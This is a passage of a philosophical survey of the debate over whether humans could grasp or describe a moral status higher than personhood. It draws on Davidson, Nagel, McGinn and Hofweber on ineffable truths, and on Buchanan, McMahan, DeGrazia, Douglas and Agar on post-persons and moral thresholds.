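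Davidson's main argument begins by tying concepts to languages, so that two groups have different conceptual schemes only if people cannot translate between their languages. If strangers made noises that nobody could translate, we would need some other way to tell whether the noises were a language. Philosophers had suggested that a language organises reality or fits the evidence. Davidson replied that organising only makes sense for a number of separate things. Somebody can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but an instruction to organise the closet itself would be baffling. Anyone who sorts the same separate things as we do must have concepts much like ours.

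Davidson also rejected the idea that a conceptual scheme is something that fits the evidence. He argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He then relied on another part of Tarski's work, a test for theories of truth called Convention T. To pass it, a theory of truth for German, stated in English, must imply sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. Davidson concluded that people cannot understand truth in a foreign language independently of translation, so nobody can understand what it would be for an untranslatable language to be largely true.

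Davidson also considered a chain of translations in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

Davidson thought the situation was less dramatic when only part of a language resists translation. Under his principle of charity, an interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most things, because otherwise the interpreter could not begin to work out what they mean. He gave the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but the rear mast stands in a different place on each. The friend may have misjudged the position of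 the mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. If he had a good view, the second explanation is more likely. But Davidson held that no general principle can settle whether people who think differently from us have different concepts or just different beliefs.

This argument is much stronger against a wholly alien mind than against the kind of post-person Agar imagines. A post-person who grew up among human beings would presumably agree with them about boats, weather and pain. Davidson accepted that people can make sense of local failures of translation, because the successful translation around them shows where they are. A single moral concept that human beings lacked could be a local failure of this kind.

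Davidson's point about belief still creates a difficulty. If the post-person claimed to count for more than people do, on grounds that people couldn't follow, they could equally conclude that it had a concept they lacked or that it had an inflated opinion of itself. On his view, the translation alone would not force them to choose one explanation over the other.

### Minds that stay at the level of nine-year-olds

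In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel replied that Davidson's position makes reality depend on what humans can conceive. Nagel had already used the example of a bat to suggest that some facts lie beyond human concepts, but his new example concerned people.

Some people's minds never develop beyond the level of a nine-year-old's. They have a language that other adults can translate, but they will never understand the general theory of relativity. Nagel asked his readers to imagine a species whose members are all like this, in a world with no cleverer beings. The theory would be just as true there, although nobody could conceive of it. If one member of the species suggested that there were truths none of them could ever understand, he would be right, and an argument that his suggestion was meaningless would be mistaken.

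Nagel then imagined higher beings who stand to ordinary adults as those adults stand to the nine-year-olds. These beings could truly say that there are things human beings cannot conceive. If the higher beings didn't exist but the world were otherwise unchanged, what they could have said about human beings would still be true.

Davidson's lecture doesn't deal with this kind of case. He said in passing that he would neglect "possible asymmetries" in translation, and Nagel's example is an asymmetry: adults can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, but not the reverse. Even if people could translate every sentence of some weaker language, that wouldn't show that there is no stronger one.

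The example makes the idea of an inexpressible truth easy to understand. But like Nagel's earlier story of bats trying to understand human beings, it gives little evidence that human adults are in that position. Readers accept the first half of the example because they know about relativity, but in the second half they must trust that there is something for the higher beings to know.

Jerry Fodor had already given a general reason to expect such limits in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a mind "epistemically bounded" if the way it works significantly limits the beliefs it can entertain. He thought nearly any serious theory of the mind would imply such limits, because every such theory gives the mind a definite structure, and a structure that makes some thoughts possible is likely to exclude others. On Hume's theory, for example, a mind's ideas are limited by the senses it has.

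McGinn developed his idea of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). Closure is relative to the type of mind, so something closed to rats may be open to monkeys, and something closed to monkeys may be open to people. Closure does not make a property any less real. Electrons, for example, exist even though monkeys cannot form the concept of one.

McGinn argued that human beings cannot understand whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People can observe their own consciousness through introspection, but not the brain processes behind it. When they look at a brain, with or without instruments, they see only things arranged in space. Scientists can infer hidden causes from what they observe, but McGinn held that they would arrive only at more spatial properties.

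An argument that people are closed to the criterion for a higher moral status would need similar detail. It would have to identify the ways people form moral concepts and explain why none of those ways could reach the criterion. The finiteness of human brains makes it likely that human thought has some limit, but it doesn't show that this criterion is beyond that limit.

It is also unclear whether McGinn's position concerns what people can represent or only what they can understand, as Hofweber (2016) remarks in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*. Vlerick and Boudry objected that people may be able to state a theory they find impossible to grasp intuitively, so the feeling of bafflement that McGinn described doesn't establish closure in his strong sense. For example, people can correctly calculate the properties of a four-dimensional cube without ever having an intuitive picture of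 it.

### Hofweber on truths beyond human minds

Hofweber tried to make the question precise by setting aside cases where people merely lack time, memory or access. Nobody could ever state the exact distance between every two grains of sand on Earth, because there are roughly 10²⁴ grains, but people can state each part of this fact and would need only more time to finish. Whether a fact can be known is also separate from whether it can be expressed. Nobody can find out whether the number of grains was odd or even on 18 February 1923, but either answer is easy to express.

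His test for a real limit is whether somebody else could help. Suppose an alien has mastered English and knows a truth that people cannot express. If the truth concerns a distant object that people cannot single out, the alien can tell them its name for the object, and they can then use that name. A truth is ineffable in the important sense only if the alien could never communicate it to human beings.

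Perhaps the alien could also supply missing properties by providing a new predicate, such as Hofweber's invented "is wallereanesfsa". Hofweber allows that this might be enough for people to represent the property, even if they didn't understand it. The problem he takes most seriously is missing structure. A creature whose sentences all had the form "this thing has that property" couldn't say that one thing is so *because* another is. Human beings have the word "because", but they may lack other forms of thought, and a new name would not provide one.

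Hofweber gives four arguments that there are such truths:

- Human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, some of which were good to eat. It would be surprising if such minds could represent everything.
- A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine aliens or gods who are as far above us as we are above the bee, and who could list facts that we cannot represent. The facts would be there whether or not the aliens were.
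- A language with a finite vocabulary and finite sentences has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers. There are more real numbers than that, and for each of them there is the fact that it is a real number. So there are more facts than sentences.
- The facts and the human ability to represent them are two different things. If they matched exactly, there ought to be an explanation, and none seems available.

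The argument from the honeybee closely resembles Nagel's, and Hofweber, who cites Nagel for it, thinks it may be the most compelling of the four. But if so much lies beyond human thought, it is puzzling that people never seem to run into it, for example by walking into a room and seeing something that no concept fits.

His explanation uses the whole numbers, including the negative ones. Adding, subtracting or multiplying any two of them produces another whole number. Someone who knew only these numbers and these operations would naturally conclude that there were no other numbers. Without division, they would never come across ½, or any of the infinitely many fractions between any two whole numbers. Hofweber suggests that the facts people can represent may be closed in the same way. The causes and explanations of such facts are generally facts that people can represent too, so ordinary inquiry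 never leads outside them. He calls this the "sub-algebra hypothesis".

The hypothesis has little effect on questions such as why the sky is blue, but it matters for questions about reality as a whole, such as whether everything is material. Hofweber (2017) warns in a blog article, *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, that people might easily mistake the part of reality they can represent for the whole of it. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2018) concludes that humility is appropriate in metaphysics but not in ordinary inquiry. The claim that no moral status could be higher than personhood is about every possible being, so it seems to call for the same humility.

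### What "all the facts" means

Hofweber then argues that this case may rest on a mistake about language. All four arguments assume what he calls "externalism", the view that facts exist independently of us, so that human beings might be able to express only some of them. On the alternative, "internalism", phrases such as "that snow is white" don't refer to things, and talk about "every fact" only sums up sentences that a speaker could use one at a time.

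The words "something" and "everything" sometimes work like this. Hofweber's daughter wants a unicorn, so she wants something, even though no unicorns exist. Here "something" holds the place of a phrase like "a unicorn" and makes no claim about the things in the world. "Everything exists" can also have two meanings. It seems obviously true as a claim about all the things there are, but it is false if it sums up every sentence of the form "such-and-such exists", because one of those sentences is "Santa exists".

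If internalism is correct, the claim that human beings can express every fact amounts to an endless series of claims: we can express that snow is white, we can express that Greece had an economic crisis, and so on for every sentence in our language. Each of these is true, so the whole claim is true, and there are no facts that only the aliens can express.

Hofweber admits that this may look like a trick. He compares it with the claim of a man who says he owns everything but restricts "everything" to his own belongings. Hofweber insists that internalism involves no such restriction, because there is no larger collection of facts from which it selects a few.

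He then applies internalism to the earlier arguments. It explains why the facts match what humans can express, since the two were never separate. For the real numbers, he sets aside limits on which objects people can refer to and lets "that" stand for any object, including a number without a name. "That is a real number" can then express the fact about each of them. As for the honeybee, he accepts the surprising consequence that no aliens could represent more facts than people can, even if they had better technology.

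Hofweber sides with internalism, though he says the issue is largely empirical, about how people use phrases like "that snow is white", and that his article doesn't settle it. He thinks that if externalism is right, people should accept that some truths are ineffable.

Other philosophers have challenged parts of this account. Eklund (2018), in *Modesty, Esotericism and Ineffability*, criticises some of Hofweber's wider claims about ontology and metaphysics. Schindler (2021), in *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*, raises a problem for Hofweber's treatment of inexpressible properties and develops a different theory of properties. Hofweber had treated missing structure as the most serious source of ineffability, but he cites an unpublished paper in which Krasimira Filcheva argues that this kind of ineffability is impossible. Her dissertation, *The Ineffable and Its Many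 Manifestations* (2017), takes a neo-Kantian approach to the subject.

Hofweber's own earlier paper raises a further difficulty, since he grants there that internalism could be true of every language while one language still expressed more than the others. If so, speakers of a weaker language could also say "we can express every fact", and by their own standards they would be right. Nagel's nine-year-olds could say it, and so could the sheep with a few hundred words, if it had a word for "fact" that worked as internalism describes. Adults who understand relativity would not be persuaded. Hofweber can answer that, in English, it is false that anyone could express more facts than English speakers can, and that whatever else the aliens have is not truth, but the nine-year-olds could say the same about relativity.

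Internalism would also be of limited use to a sceptic about post-persons. If it is correct and there is a fact about why some capacity gives a being a higher status, human beings can in principle express that fact. But Hofweber's "in principle" allows unlimited time and memory, so the necessary sentence might be far too long for anybody to say. Expressing a fact in his sense doesn't require understanding it either, so a person could have a correct sentence about the higher status and understand it no better than "is wallereanesfsa".

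## 2009 to 2012: Buchanan's challenge and the first descriptions of a higher status

Philosophers can ask whether some facts lie beyond human thought without saying which ones. The debate about human enhancement involved a specific case, a moral status above personhood. In 2009 Allen Buchanan argued that there was little reason to believe in such a status, partly because nobody had explained what would qualify a being for it.

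The question grew out of worries about biotechnology. George Annas warned in 2002 that genetically "improved" humans would come to see everyone else as an inferior subspecies, suitable for exploitation, slavery or even extermination. Acting on that belief would be a terrible wrong. But *Can There Be Post-Persons* (Neiders 2015) takes up what Buchanan called a "more profound worry", that the improved humans might really have a higher moral status, and that some of what they did to other people might therefore not be wrong.

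### The moral equality assumption

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, Buchanan assumed that all who have the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status. He called this the moral equality assumption and explained the equality by treating personhood as a threshold, so being especially good at practical reason or mutual accountability does not raise a person's moral status. Neiders compares this to a driving licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights.

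Buchanan then considered a person whose practical reason, ability to take part in mutual accountability, or awareness of herself as an agent whose interests persist over time had been greatly increased. He thought she would presumably be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. Anyone who believes in post-persons therefore seems to need a new threshold, and Buchanan found the belief unconvincing without an account of what it would be like. In a later book, which Neiders quotes, he asked, "How can we explore the moral implications of what we cannot imagine?"

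He did not claim to have shown that post-persons are impossible, and he warned against letting readers "confuse a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence". Sometimes we cannot imagine something because it is incoherent. Agar points out that we cannot imagine an enhanced mathematician proving that the square root of 2 is a fraction. No such proof could exist, because if √2 were a fraction in its lowest terms, its top and bottom numbers would both have to be even, and the fraction could be reduced further. Nobody has derived a similar contradiction from the idea of a post-person.

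Agar sorts Buchanan's doubts into three obstacles:

- The logic of thresholds. If having more of a capacity makes no difference once a being has crossed the threshold, it is hard to see how enhancement could raise a person's status.
- Improving on inviolability. Buchanan holds that persons are inviolable, which roughly means that others may not sacrifice them for the greater good. If people already have this protection, a post-person doesn't seem to have anything better to gain.
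- Describing the criterion. It is easy to imagine beings who are cleverer than people, but difficult to see why this would put them in a higher moral category.

Agar regards the last of these as the most serious. The other two have possible answers that don't require saying what a post-person's special capacity would be.

### Strong and weak thresholds

Agar draws on a classification by Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, to answer the puzzle about thresholds. Above a "strong" threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacity changes a being's status. Above a "weak" threshold, moderate improvements don't change it, but larger ones could.

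Agar's example is a language school that uses a test to sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. If everyone who scores between 30 and 70 goes into the intermediate class, students who score 35 and 65 get the same lessons, even though one speaks much better Spanish. That difference doesn't affect their placement, but a student who improved from 65 to 90 would move up to the advanced class.

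Personhood could work in the same way. If we could measure practical reason on a scale, the minimum for personhood might be 40, and every human person might fall between 40 and 60. The moral equality of human beings would then show that differences of up to 20 points don't affect status, but it wouldn't show whether a being with a score of 500 had a higher status.

This also shows that the moral equality assumption is ambiguous. Agar's post-persons still meet the sufficient conditions for being a person, so if all beings who meet those conditions have equal status, post-persons are impossible by assumption. The equality we observe among human beings supports only the narrower claim that all mere persons have the same status. Buchanan needs another reason to extend that claim to every possible person.

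He may have one if practical reason is a capacity that a being either has or lacks. Neiders suspects that this intuition is behind Buchanan's view. He illustrates it with Harry Frankfurt's theory that persons are beings with second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has one. It seems that a being could keep getting better at forming such desires without becoming a different kind of being. Neiders therefore thinks the puzzle is too complicated to solve by stipulating a new kind of threshold. In his view, Agar's answer works only if the abilities that define personhood aren't all-or-nothing, or if some other capacity, unrelated to personhood, could raise a being's status.

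Agar says only that a weak threshold permits a higher status, without settling whether one exists. The Spanish example shows why this result is modest. A school can choose the boundaries between its classes and explain them by what it teaches in each, but a defender of post-persons cannot choose where the moral boundary lies and still has to explain what changes beyond it.

### How much it takes to justify a sacrifice

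Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) answers the puzzle about inviolability by arguing that most people don't really believe that anyone is inviolable. They think it is wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, but they would make an exception if this were the only way to stop others from killing a very large number of innocent people. Agar gives the example of sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant to prevent the reactor from destroying a town.

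McMahan thinks people are right to allow such exceptions, because absolute prohibitions give enormous weight to trivial differences. If torture is absolutely forbidden, some act must only just count as torture, and another, very slightly less bad for the victim, must only just fail to count. The absolutist would allow the milder act if needed to prevent a great catastrophe, but would forbid the other even to prevent a vastly worse one.

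He concludes that every individual is violable to some degree. To judge by their behaviour, most people think almost any human interest can justify killing an animal, even the interest in a slightly tastier meal, but they demand much stronger reasons for killing a person. A being with a higher status than a person could be one whose sacrifice required even stronger reasons.

McMahan supposes we all agree that someone may kill one innocent person only if this is the sole means of preventing the wrongful killing of about a thousand others. He finds it plausible that it could be permissible to kill one innocent person to save only 950 or 900 "supra-persons", his term for post-persons. It might also be wrong to kill one innocent supra-person to save a thousand ordinary people, and justifying the killing might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000.

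Neiders objects that the argument is invalid, because the fact that it is sometimes right to sacrifice an innocent person doesn't imply that inviolability comes in degrees. Similarly, a doctor may break a patient's confidence if the patient is about to kill somebody. This doesn't imply that some patients have a stronger claim to confidentiality than others, since the same rule and exception may apply to everyone.

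The objection defeats an inference that rests on emergencies alone. But McMahan also appeals to the different reasons people demand for killing animals, fetuses and adults. And to answer Buchanan's puzzle, he only needs to show that one being could coherently have stronger protection than another. If saving a thousand lives can justify sacrificing a person, we can suppose without contradiction that sacrificing some other being would require saving two thousand.

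McMahan's numbers also don't isolate moral status. He stipulates that supra-persons have a much greater capacity for well-being than people do and live longer, so each of them would lose more by dying. Saving 900 of them might therefore prevent as much loss as saving a thousand ordinary people, even if everybody's losses counted equally. A cleaner test would compare beings who would lose equally by dying. We would then have to say why the supra-person's life deserves more protection, and McMahan doesn't explain this in his account of degrees.

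### New capacities

McMahan defined supra-persons as beings whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He had read drafts of Buchanan's paper and suspected Buchanan was right that having more of the capacities we already have would not be enough for a higher status. He noted that people don't usually attribute their own status to something that animals have to a lesser degree.

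However, he suggested that enhancing several capacities together could produce a new one. He thought this had happened before. Self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged as capacities found in animals improved together, and now differ in kind from anything animals have. Something similar might happen to human capacities.

McMahan acknowledged that it is hard to imagine a psychological capacity that people lack but that would be relevant to moral status. He offered two suggestions.

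One was free will, which many people have said places human beings above animals. Most of them probably meant libertarian free will, a power of choice that we could not have if earlier events determined everything we do. Many philosophers now doubt that human beings have this power, and some think the idea is incoherent. McMahan asks us to suppose that it is coherent and does matter for moral status, but that people have been wrong to think they have it. Supra-persons could then have the capacity that people believed raised them above animals.

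If these suppositions are correct, this example comes close to meeting Buchanan's demand. People can say what the capacity is, and many of them already accept it as a reason for a difference in status. They would be correctly describing a higher status without ever having had the capacity that constitutes it. But these are substantial suppositions. If libertarian free will is incoherent, the example describes no possible capacity. If it is coherent but people lack it, they need another explanation of why they rank above sheep.

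McMahan's other suggestion starts from empathy, which many consider important or even necessary for moral agency. Supra-persons might have a better capacity, the ability to experience another individual's mental states while reflecting on those experiences from their own point of view. A supra-person sitting beside a frightened patient would feel the patient's fear and think about it calmly at the same time. McMahan said that this would require a divided consciousness, but he regarded it as an extreme case of a fragmentation that people increasingly recognise in their own minds.

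This is a good functional description, and it shows how the capacity could be useful. A doctor who felt exactly what her patients felt would make fewer mistakes about their pain. The moral argument is weaker. Empathy helps people act well, but few would say that more empathetic people have a stronger right to life. McMahan needs to explain why the new capacity would be different.

Douglas suggested a capacity for new forms of cooperation instead. This connects naturally to theories that base personhood on mutual accountability, since holding one another to account is a form of cooperation. A sheep cannot take part in it, whatever people do to include it, and there might be some further practice from which people are excluded just as completely.

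A new form of cooperation doesn't automatically bring a higher status. Surgeons and orchestral musicians cooperate in ways that most people couldn't, but nobody thinks this gives them a higher moral status. A description of the new practice would have to show that it shares whatever makes mutual accountability morally important. Philosophers disagree about what that is, so it is hard to say what the description should contain.

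McMahan conceded that his speculations "prove nothing", but he was suspicious of the view that people and supra-persons would share a single highest status, with all animals below them. He called it "too congenial to be true". If it were correct, people and supra-persons would have equal status despite a difference in psychological capacity even larger than the one that supposedly separates people from animals.

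He also considered whether species membership could explain why people have a higher status than animals. He rejected this explanation, and pointed out that even if it were true, it wouldn't rule out a higher status for supra-persons, because they might belong to a different species. He thought it would be odd if we then needed a biologist to tell us how much they count.

### DeGrazia's beings of 2145

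David DeGrazia took up Buchanan's challenge by describing post-persons in more detail. He imagined a world in 2145 where a separate population has evolved from human beings through carefully planned genetic changes. Its members typically learn ten to twelve languages, because they never lose a small child's ability to absorb them. Their average memory would be prodigious by our standards. With little or no effort, they can detect how their genes, upbringing and present surroundings incline them to think or act in certain ways.

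They are also far more rational than people, and are embarrassed by how prone their ancestors were to superstition, prejudice and logical fallacies. They marvel at how even unenhanced philosophers and scientists deceive themselves about their motives.

DeGrazia gave most attention to their moral abilities. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. They foresee the consequences of their choices much better than people can. They do what they think is right so reliably that they regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. DeGrazia called them "reliable" moral agents and ordinary people "haphazard" ones.

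In DeGrazia's story, the post-persons disagree about whether their superiority gives them a higher moral status. Some think that only they are nearly inviolable, and that ordinary people can be sacrificed for a large enough benefit to others, even outside extreme emergencies. They blame the human belief to the contrary on "the usual narcissism and lack of imagination". Some in this group would still give people's interests more consideration than those of animals, while others would place people and animals at the same level.

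Other post-persons reject the hierarchy. Some believe that personhood is enough for full moral status, so it makes no difference that post-persons are much better at being persons. The most egalitarian think that all sentient beings count equally, and they cite Bentham and Singer as ancient authorities, although doing so is somewhat unfashionable.

DeGrazia did not know which of them was right, but he defended a comparison. He argued that post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above people as people have for ranking themselves above animals. His argument depends on the idea that accountability comes in degrees:

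1. Some beings that are not moral agents are slightly accountable. We can expect a well-trained dog not to bite friends of the family, and a small child not to hit other children.
2. People who rank persons above dogs on the basis of accountability must therefore be relying on the fact that dogs have so much less of it.
3. So they must accept that a large enough difference in degree can amount to a difference in kind.
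4. The difference between haphazard and reliable moral agents is also very large, so post-persons could reason in the same way about us.

The debate among the post-persons bears on Buchanan's demand because these beings fully understand their own capacities and still can't agree on whether those capacities raise their status, just as human philosophers disagree about personhood.

Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, objected that DeGrazia's comparison presupposes that the moral equality assumption is false, and that DeGrazia had given no reason to disbelieve that assumption. DeGrazia can reply that the analogy with dogs is a reason. Whether this reply works depends on whether dogs have a little of what people have.

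### More admirable, but not higher

Buchanan (2011), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, replied that DeGrazia's beings would be more morally admirable than people but would not have a higher moral status. Similarly, someone who risks her life to hide refugees is more admirable than a neighbour who keeps his door shut, but a doctor treating them both should not give her priority for that reason.

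Buchanan also rejected the analogy with dogs. He was concerned with accountability for reasons, not accountability in the loose sense of meeting other people's expectations. He argued that the most intelligent dogs lack even a weak form of accountability for reasons. A trained dog comes when called, but it cannot ask whether the call was justified or offer an excuse for staying away.

Buchanan thought that having this capacity makes a great difference to how others may treat a being. They must reason with it and not manipulate it like an object. They may coerce it only under certain conditions, and it becomes appropriate to hold it responsible for what it does. He had difficulty seeing how merely having more of the same capacity could make a comparable difference.

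Buchanan was asking anyone who describes a higher status to identify new ways in which others must treat the being, and to explain why its capacity calls for them. A list of impressive abilities would not be enough. McMahan's account of violability includes a change in treatment, but his numbers only strengthen an existing protection. Buchanan wanted a change as significant as the one from manipulating a being to reasoning with it.

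Buchanan then presented DeGrazia with a dilemma. DeGrazia could give up the idea that personhood is a threshold and accept the unpopular scalar view, on which the more capable of any two accountable beings has the higher status. Or he could keep the threshold, but then he would have to admit that he couldn't say where the next one lies.

The second option is less damaging than Buchanan suggests if it only means that DeGrazia cannot locate an exact line. We don't know exactly when childhood ends, but we know that a forty-year-old is an adult, and Buchanan himself allowed that accountability may have borderline cases. However, we can recognise the forty-year-old as an adult because we know what adulthood is and why it matters. Even if DeGrazia's beings are far beyond any plausible line, we would still need to know what the line separates, so the dilemma leads back to the difficulty of describing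 the criterion.

Buchanan holds that all persons are equal and that they are superior to other animals. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that there is no principled way to reconcile these claims. On the view it defends, crossing a threshold changes a being's status only moderately, and large differences in status depend on how far two beings are from the threshold. An exceptionally capable person would then count for more than one who only just qualifies. This would make a higher status easier to understand, since a post-person would be much further above the threshold, but it would give up the equality that Buchanan wanted to explain.

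### One status, different interests

DeGrazia distinguished two models of moral status. On the Respect Model, which is roughly Buchanan's view, animals count morally, but persons all share a higher status that makes them almost inviolable. DeGrazia argued that anyone who accepts this model should also accept an even higher status for post-persons. He tentatively preferred the Interests Model, on which every being that can feel has the same moral status, and differences in how we should treat such beings depend on their interests, capacities and circumstances.

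He tested this model with a lifeboat case. Four people and a dog are aboard, and all five will drown unless one goes overboard. Even most defenders of animals agree that it should be the dog. The Respect Model explains this judgment by the higher status of persons, but DeGrazia pointed out that a person may simply have more to lose by dying.

The Interests Model also explains why cruelty to animals is wrong, and it doesn't imply that infants or people with severe cognitive impairments have a lower status than other people. Its main difficulty is accounting for everything that seems morally special about persons. For instance, it is normally wrong to force a competent adult to see a doctor for his own good, but it is fine to drag a dog to the vet. DeGrazia replied that this difference need not be one of status, since we also override the wishes of young children without thinking they count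 for less than adults. He considered it an open question whether every such case could be explained this way.

Buchanan thought that accounts based on interests seem to debunk the idea of different moral statuses, and he preferred to explain the difference between people and rats in terms of respect. But if the Interests Model is correct, there is no next status to describe, so his demand for a description loses its point. We would only have to describe stronger interests, which may be much easier. Some later authors have developed this approach.

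The Interests Model doesn't give post-persons a higher status than people, which DeGrazia counted as an advantage. Douglas was sympathetic to the model but doubted that this was one. He noted that one being can be owed more than another because its interests matter more, or because it has more interests or stronger ones. The model rules out only the first reason. DeGrazia's post-persons would probably have many more interests than people, and much stronger ones. A hospital might therefore still be right to deny an ordinary patient basic treatment in order to give a post-person sophisticated treatment, and having the same moral status would be little comfort to the patient.

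Douglas's deeper objection was that our wish to avoid a lower status has no bearing on whether we have one. DeGrazia had praised the Interests Model for avoiding any credible charge of self-serving bias. Douglas replied that anyone who adopted the model partly because it protects people from being outranked would be open to that charge.

The warning also applies to Buchanan's view, which puts people in the highest category. In an earlier paper that Neiders quotes, Douglas wrote that humanity would be surprisingly lucky if the threshold for maximum moral status lay just below the abilities of an ordinary adult. But suspicion of bias can only weaken our confidence that nothing ranks above us. It doesn't provide a criterion for a higher status, and a sceptic might have good reasons for a comforting conclusion.

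In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas expressed sympathy for Agar's claim that post-persons are possible. Agar meanwhile drew a different lesson from DeGrazia's attempt to describe them, claiming in *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* that all such descriptions predictably fail because mere persons cannot understand what the descriptions would have to convey.

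## 2012 to 2014: Agar's argument that those who fail a criterion cannot describe it

Agar argued three times that descriptions of post-persons fail. *Why we can't really say what post-persons are*, his two-page reply to DeGrazia from 2012, gives a brief version of the argument. His main paper, which went online the same year, gives the fullest reasoning. Agar (2013) returned to the subject in *Truly Human Enhancement*, usually dated 2014, and called it the "expressibility problem", as some later authors do.

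### The steps of the argument

The argument applies to theories on which a cognitive capacity constitutes a moral status. Agar does not number his steps, but they amount to this:

1. A being has a certain moral status because it has a certain cognitive capacity, such as a form of practical reasoning.
2. To describe the criterion for that status adequately, a being must properly understand the capacity.
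3. Anyone who properly understands a form of reasoning can carry it out, at least under some circumstances.
4. Anyone who can carry it out, however badly, has the capacity.
5. So any being that properly understands the capacity meets the criterion.
6. So a being that does not meet the criterion cannot adequately describe it.

By definition, a mere person meets no criterion for a status above personhood. So if such a status exists and rests on a cognitive capacity, mere persons cannot adequately describe its criterion.

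The argument is valid as long as "properly understand" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. It doesn't show that any higher status exists. Agar says that our "apparent cluelessness" is also compatible with there being no higher criteria, and he gives separate reasons for believing in them.

If Agar's argument works, it deprives Buchanan of a piece of evidence. Suppose someone thinks a higher status is as likely to exist as not. If none exists, nobody will ever describe one adequately. Suppose also that, if one does exist, people had an even chance of describing it by now. Their failure should then lower her confidence that it exists from one half to one third. But if people were bound to fail whether or not it exists, their failure isn't evidence either way, and her confidence should stay at one half.

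Several critics have published objections to this reasoning, and their names appear with them below. The other objections don't come from the published debate.

### "Typically" and "necessarily"

Agar states his conclusion more strongly in the abstract than in the body of the main paper. In the body, he writes that beings who don't satisfy a cognitive criterion are "typically unable to properly understand it". In the abstract, he describes the higher statuses as "necessarily beyond human expressive powers".

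Agar's book keeps the word "typically" in a sentence that Mihailov and Dragomir (2018) quote in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*. They still read the sentence as saying that mere persons cannot "in principle" describe a higher status, just as someone with an intermediate knowledge of mathematics cannot express what advanced knowledge is like. Their comparison suits the weaker claim, qualified by "typically", better because an intermediate student can become an advanced one by studying.

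Steps 3 and 4 allow no exceptions, so if they are true, the conclusion should use "never" instead of "typically". "Typically" would be right if a being could sometimes understand a form of reasoning without being able to perform it, or perform it without gaining the status. Agar doesn't say when either would happen.

"Necessarily" is ambiguous too. It is necessarily true that no bachelor is married, but any particular bachelor may still marry. Similarly, the argument implies that nobody who understands the higher criterion is a mere person, but not that any particular human is incapable of coming to understand it. To show that, Agar would need a fact about human minds, like the one McGinn tried to supply for consciousness.

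This makes the thesis hard to test. Suppose a philosopher published an excellent account of a higher status and understood it. According to step 4, she and every reader who properly understood her article would be post-persons, so she would not be a counterexample. It would also be harder to justify sacrificing those readers once they had read it. Agar accepts the principle behind this, since he says that if we really understood the reasoning that constitutes post-personhood, we would satisfy the criteria. But it would be strange if two equally able people differed in moral status because only one of them had read an article. He could reply that anyone able to learn the reasoning already had the capacity, but then some human beings may have been post-persons all along.

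The weaker word is enough for Agar's dispute with Buchanan. If people had a 90 per cent chance of failing to describe a higher status that existed, their failure should lower confidence that it exists only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent.

### Gödel with pencil and paper

Agar supports step 3 with an example from mathematics. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided, provided that a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. Someone might confidently repeat that arithmetic is incomplete. But according to Agar, when we ask whether she really understands the theorem, we want to know whether she could perform the key steps of the proof with pencil and paper. Some people do this more easily than others, but everyone who understands the theorem should be able to do it under some circumstances.

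In outline, she would have to do the following:

- Give every sentence and every proof in the system a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers.
- Write an arithmetical formula that is true of a number exactly when the system has no proof of the sentence with that number.
- Use this formula to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.
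- Show that if the system proved G, it would also prove that it had a proof of G, and would therefore contradict itself.

So a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is true. (Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption to show that the system cannot refute G either.)

The example is convincing about what it takes to understand the proof. But many people who couldn't produce these steps can state the theorem exactly, explain which systems it covers, and correct others who misuse it. It would be odd to say that they cannot adequately describe what Gödel proved, even though they don't understand why it is true.

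A criterion for moral status is more like the theorem than the proof. "A being is a person if it is capable of practical reason" is short, and someone could know it without being able to say why practical reason matters. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than step 6, namely that people who lack a capacity may be unable to explain why it raises a being's status, even if they can state the criterion.

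Following a proof falls between performing it and merely believing its conclusion. Many students can check every line of a proof on the blackboard but couldn't reproduce it the next day. If following is enough for understanding, people might understand a post-person's reasoning if the post-person took them through it. Agar could count following as a halting performance, but then he would have to say that people who can only follow along are post-persons too.

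### Describing what one cannot do

People often describe capacities they don't have. A physiologist who can't echolocate can still explain how a bat judges the distance to an insect from the delay of the echo. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in air, so an echo that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from something about 1.7 metres away (343 × 0.01 ÷ 2). She can say much more about how the bat's brain uses such delays.

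Echolocation is a form of perception, so Agar could say that it falls outside his thesis. Language acquisition is harder to exclude. Small children absorb the grammar of any language spoken around them, and linguists can describe the stages of this process even though they lost the ability long ago. DeGrazia's post-persons keep the ability for life, and readers have no trouble understanding that part of his story.

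Agar thinks people can imagine many of an enhanced being's mental feats, so he doesn't need to deny that they can give a functional description of a capacity they lack. His claim is about understanding a form of reasoning from the inside.

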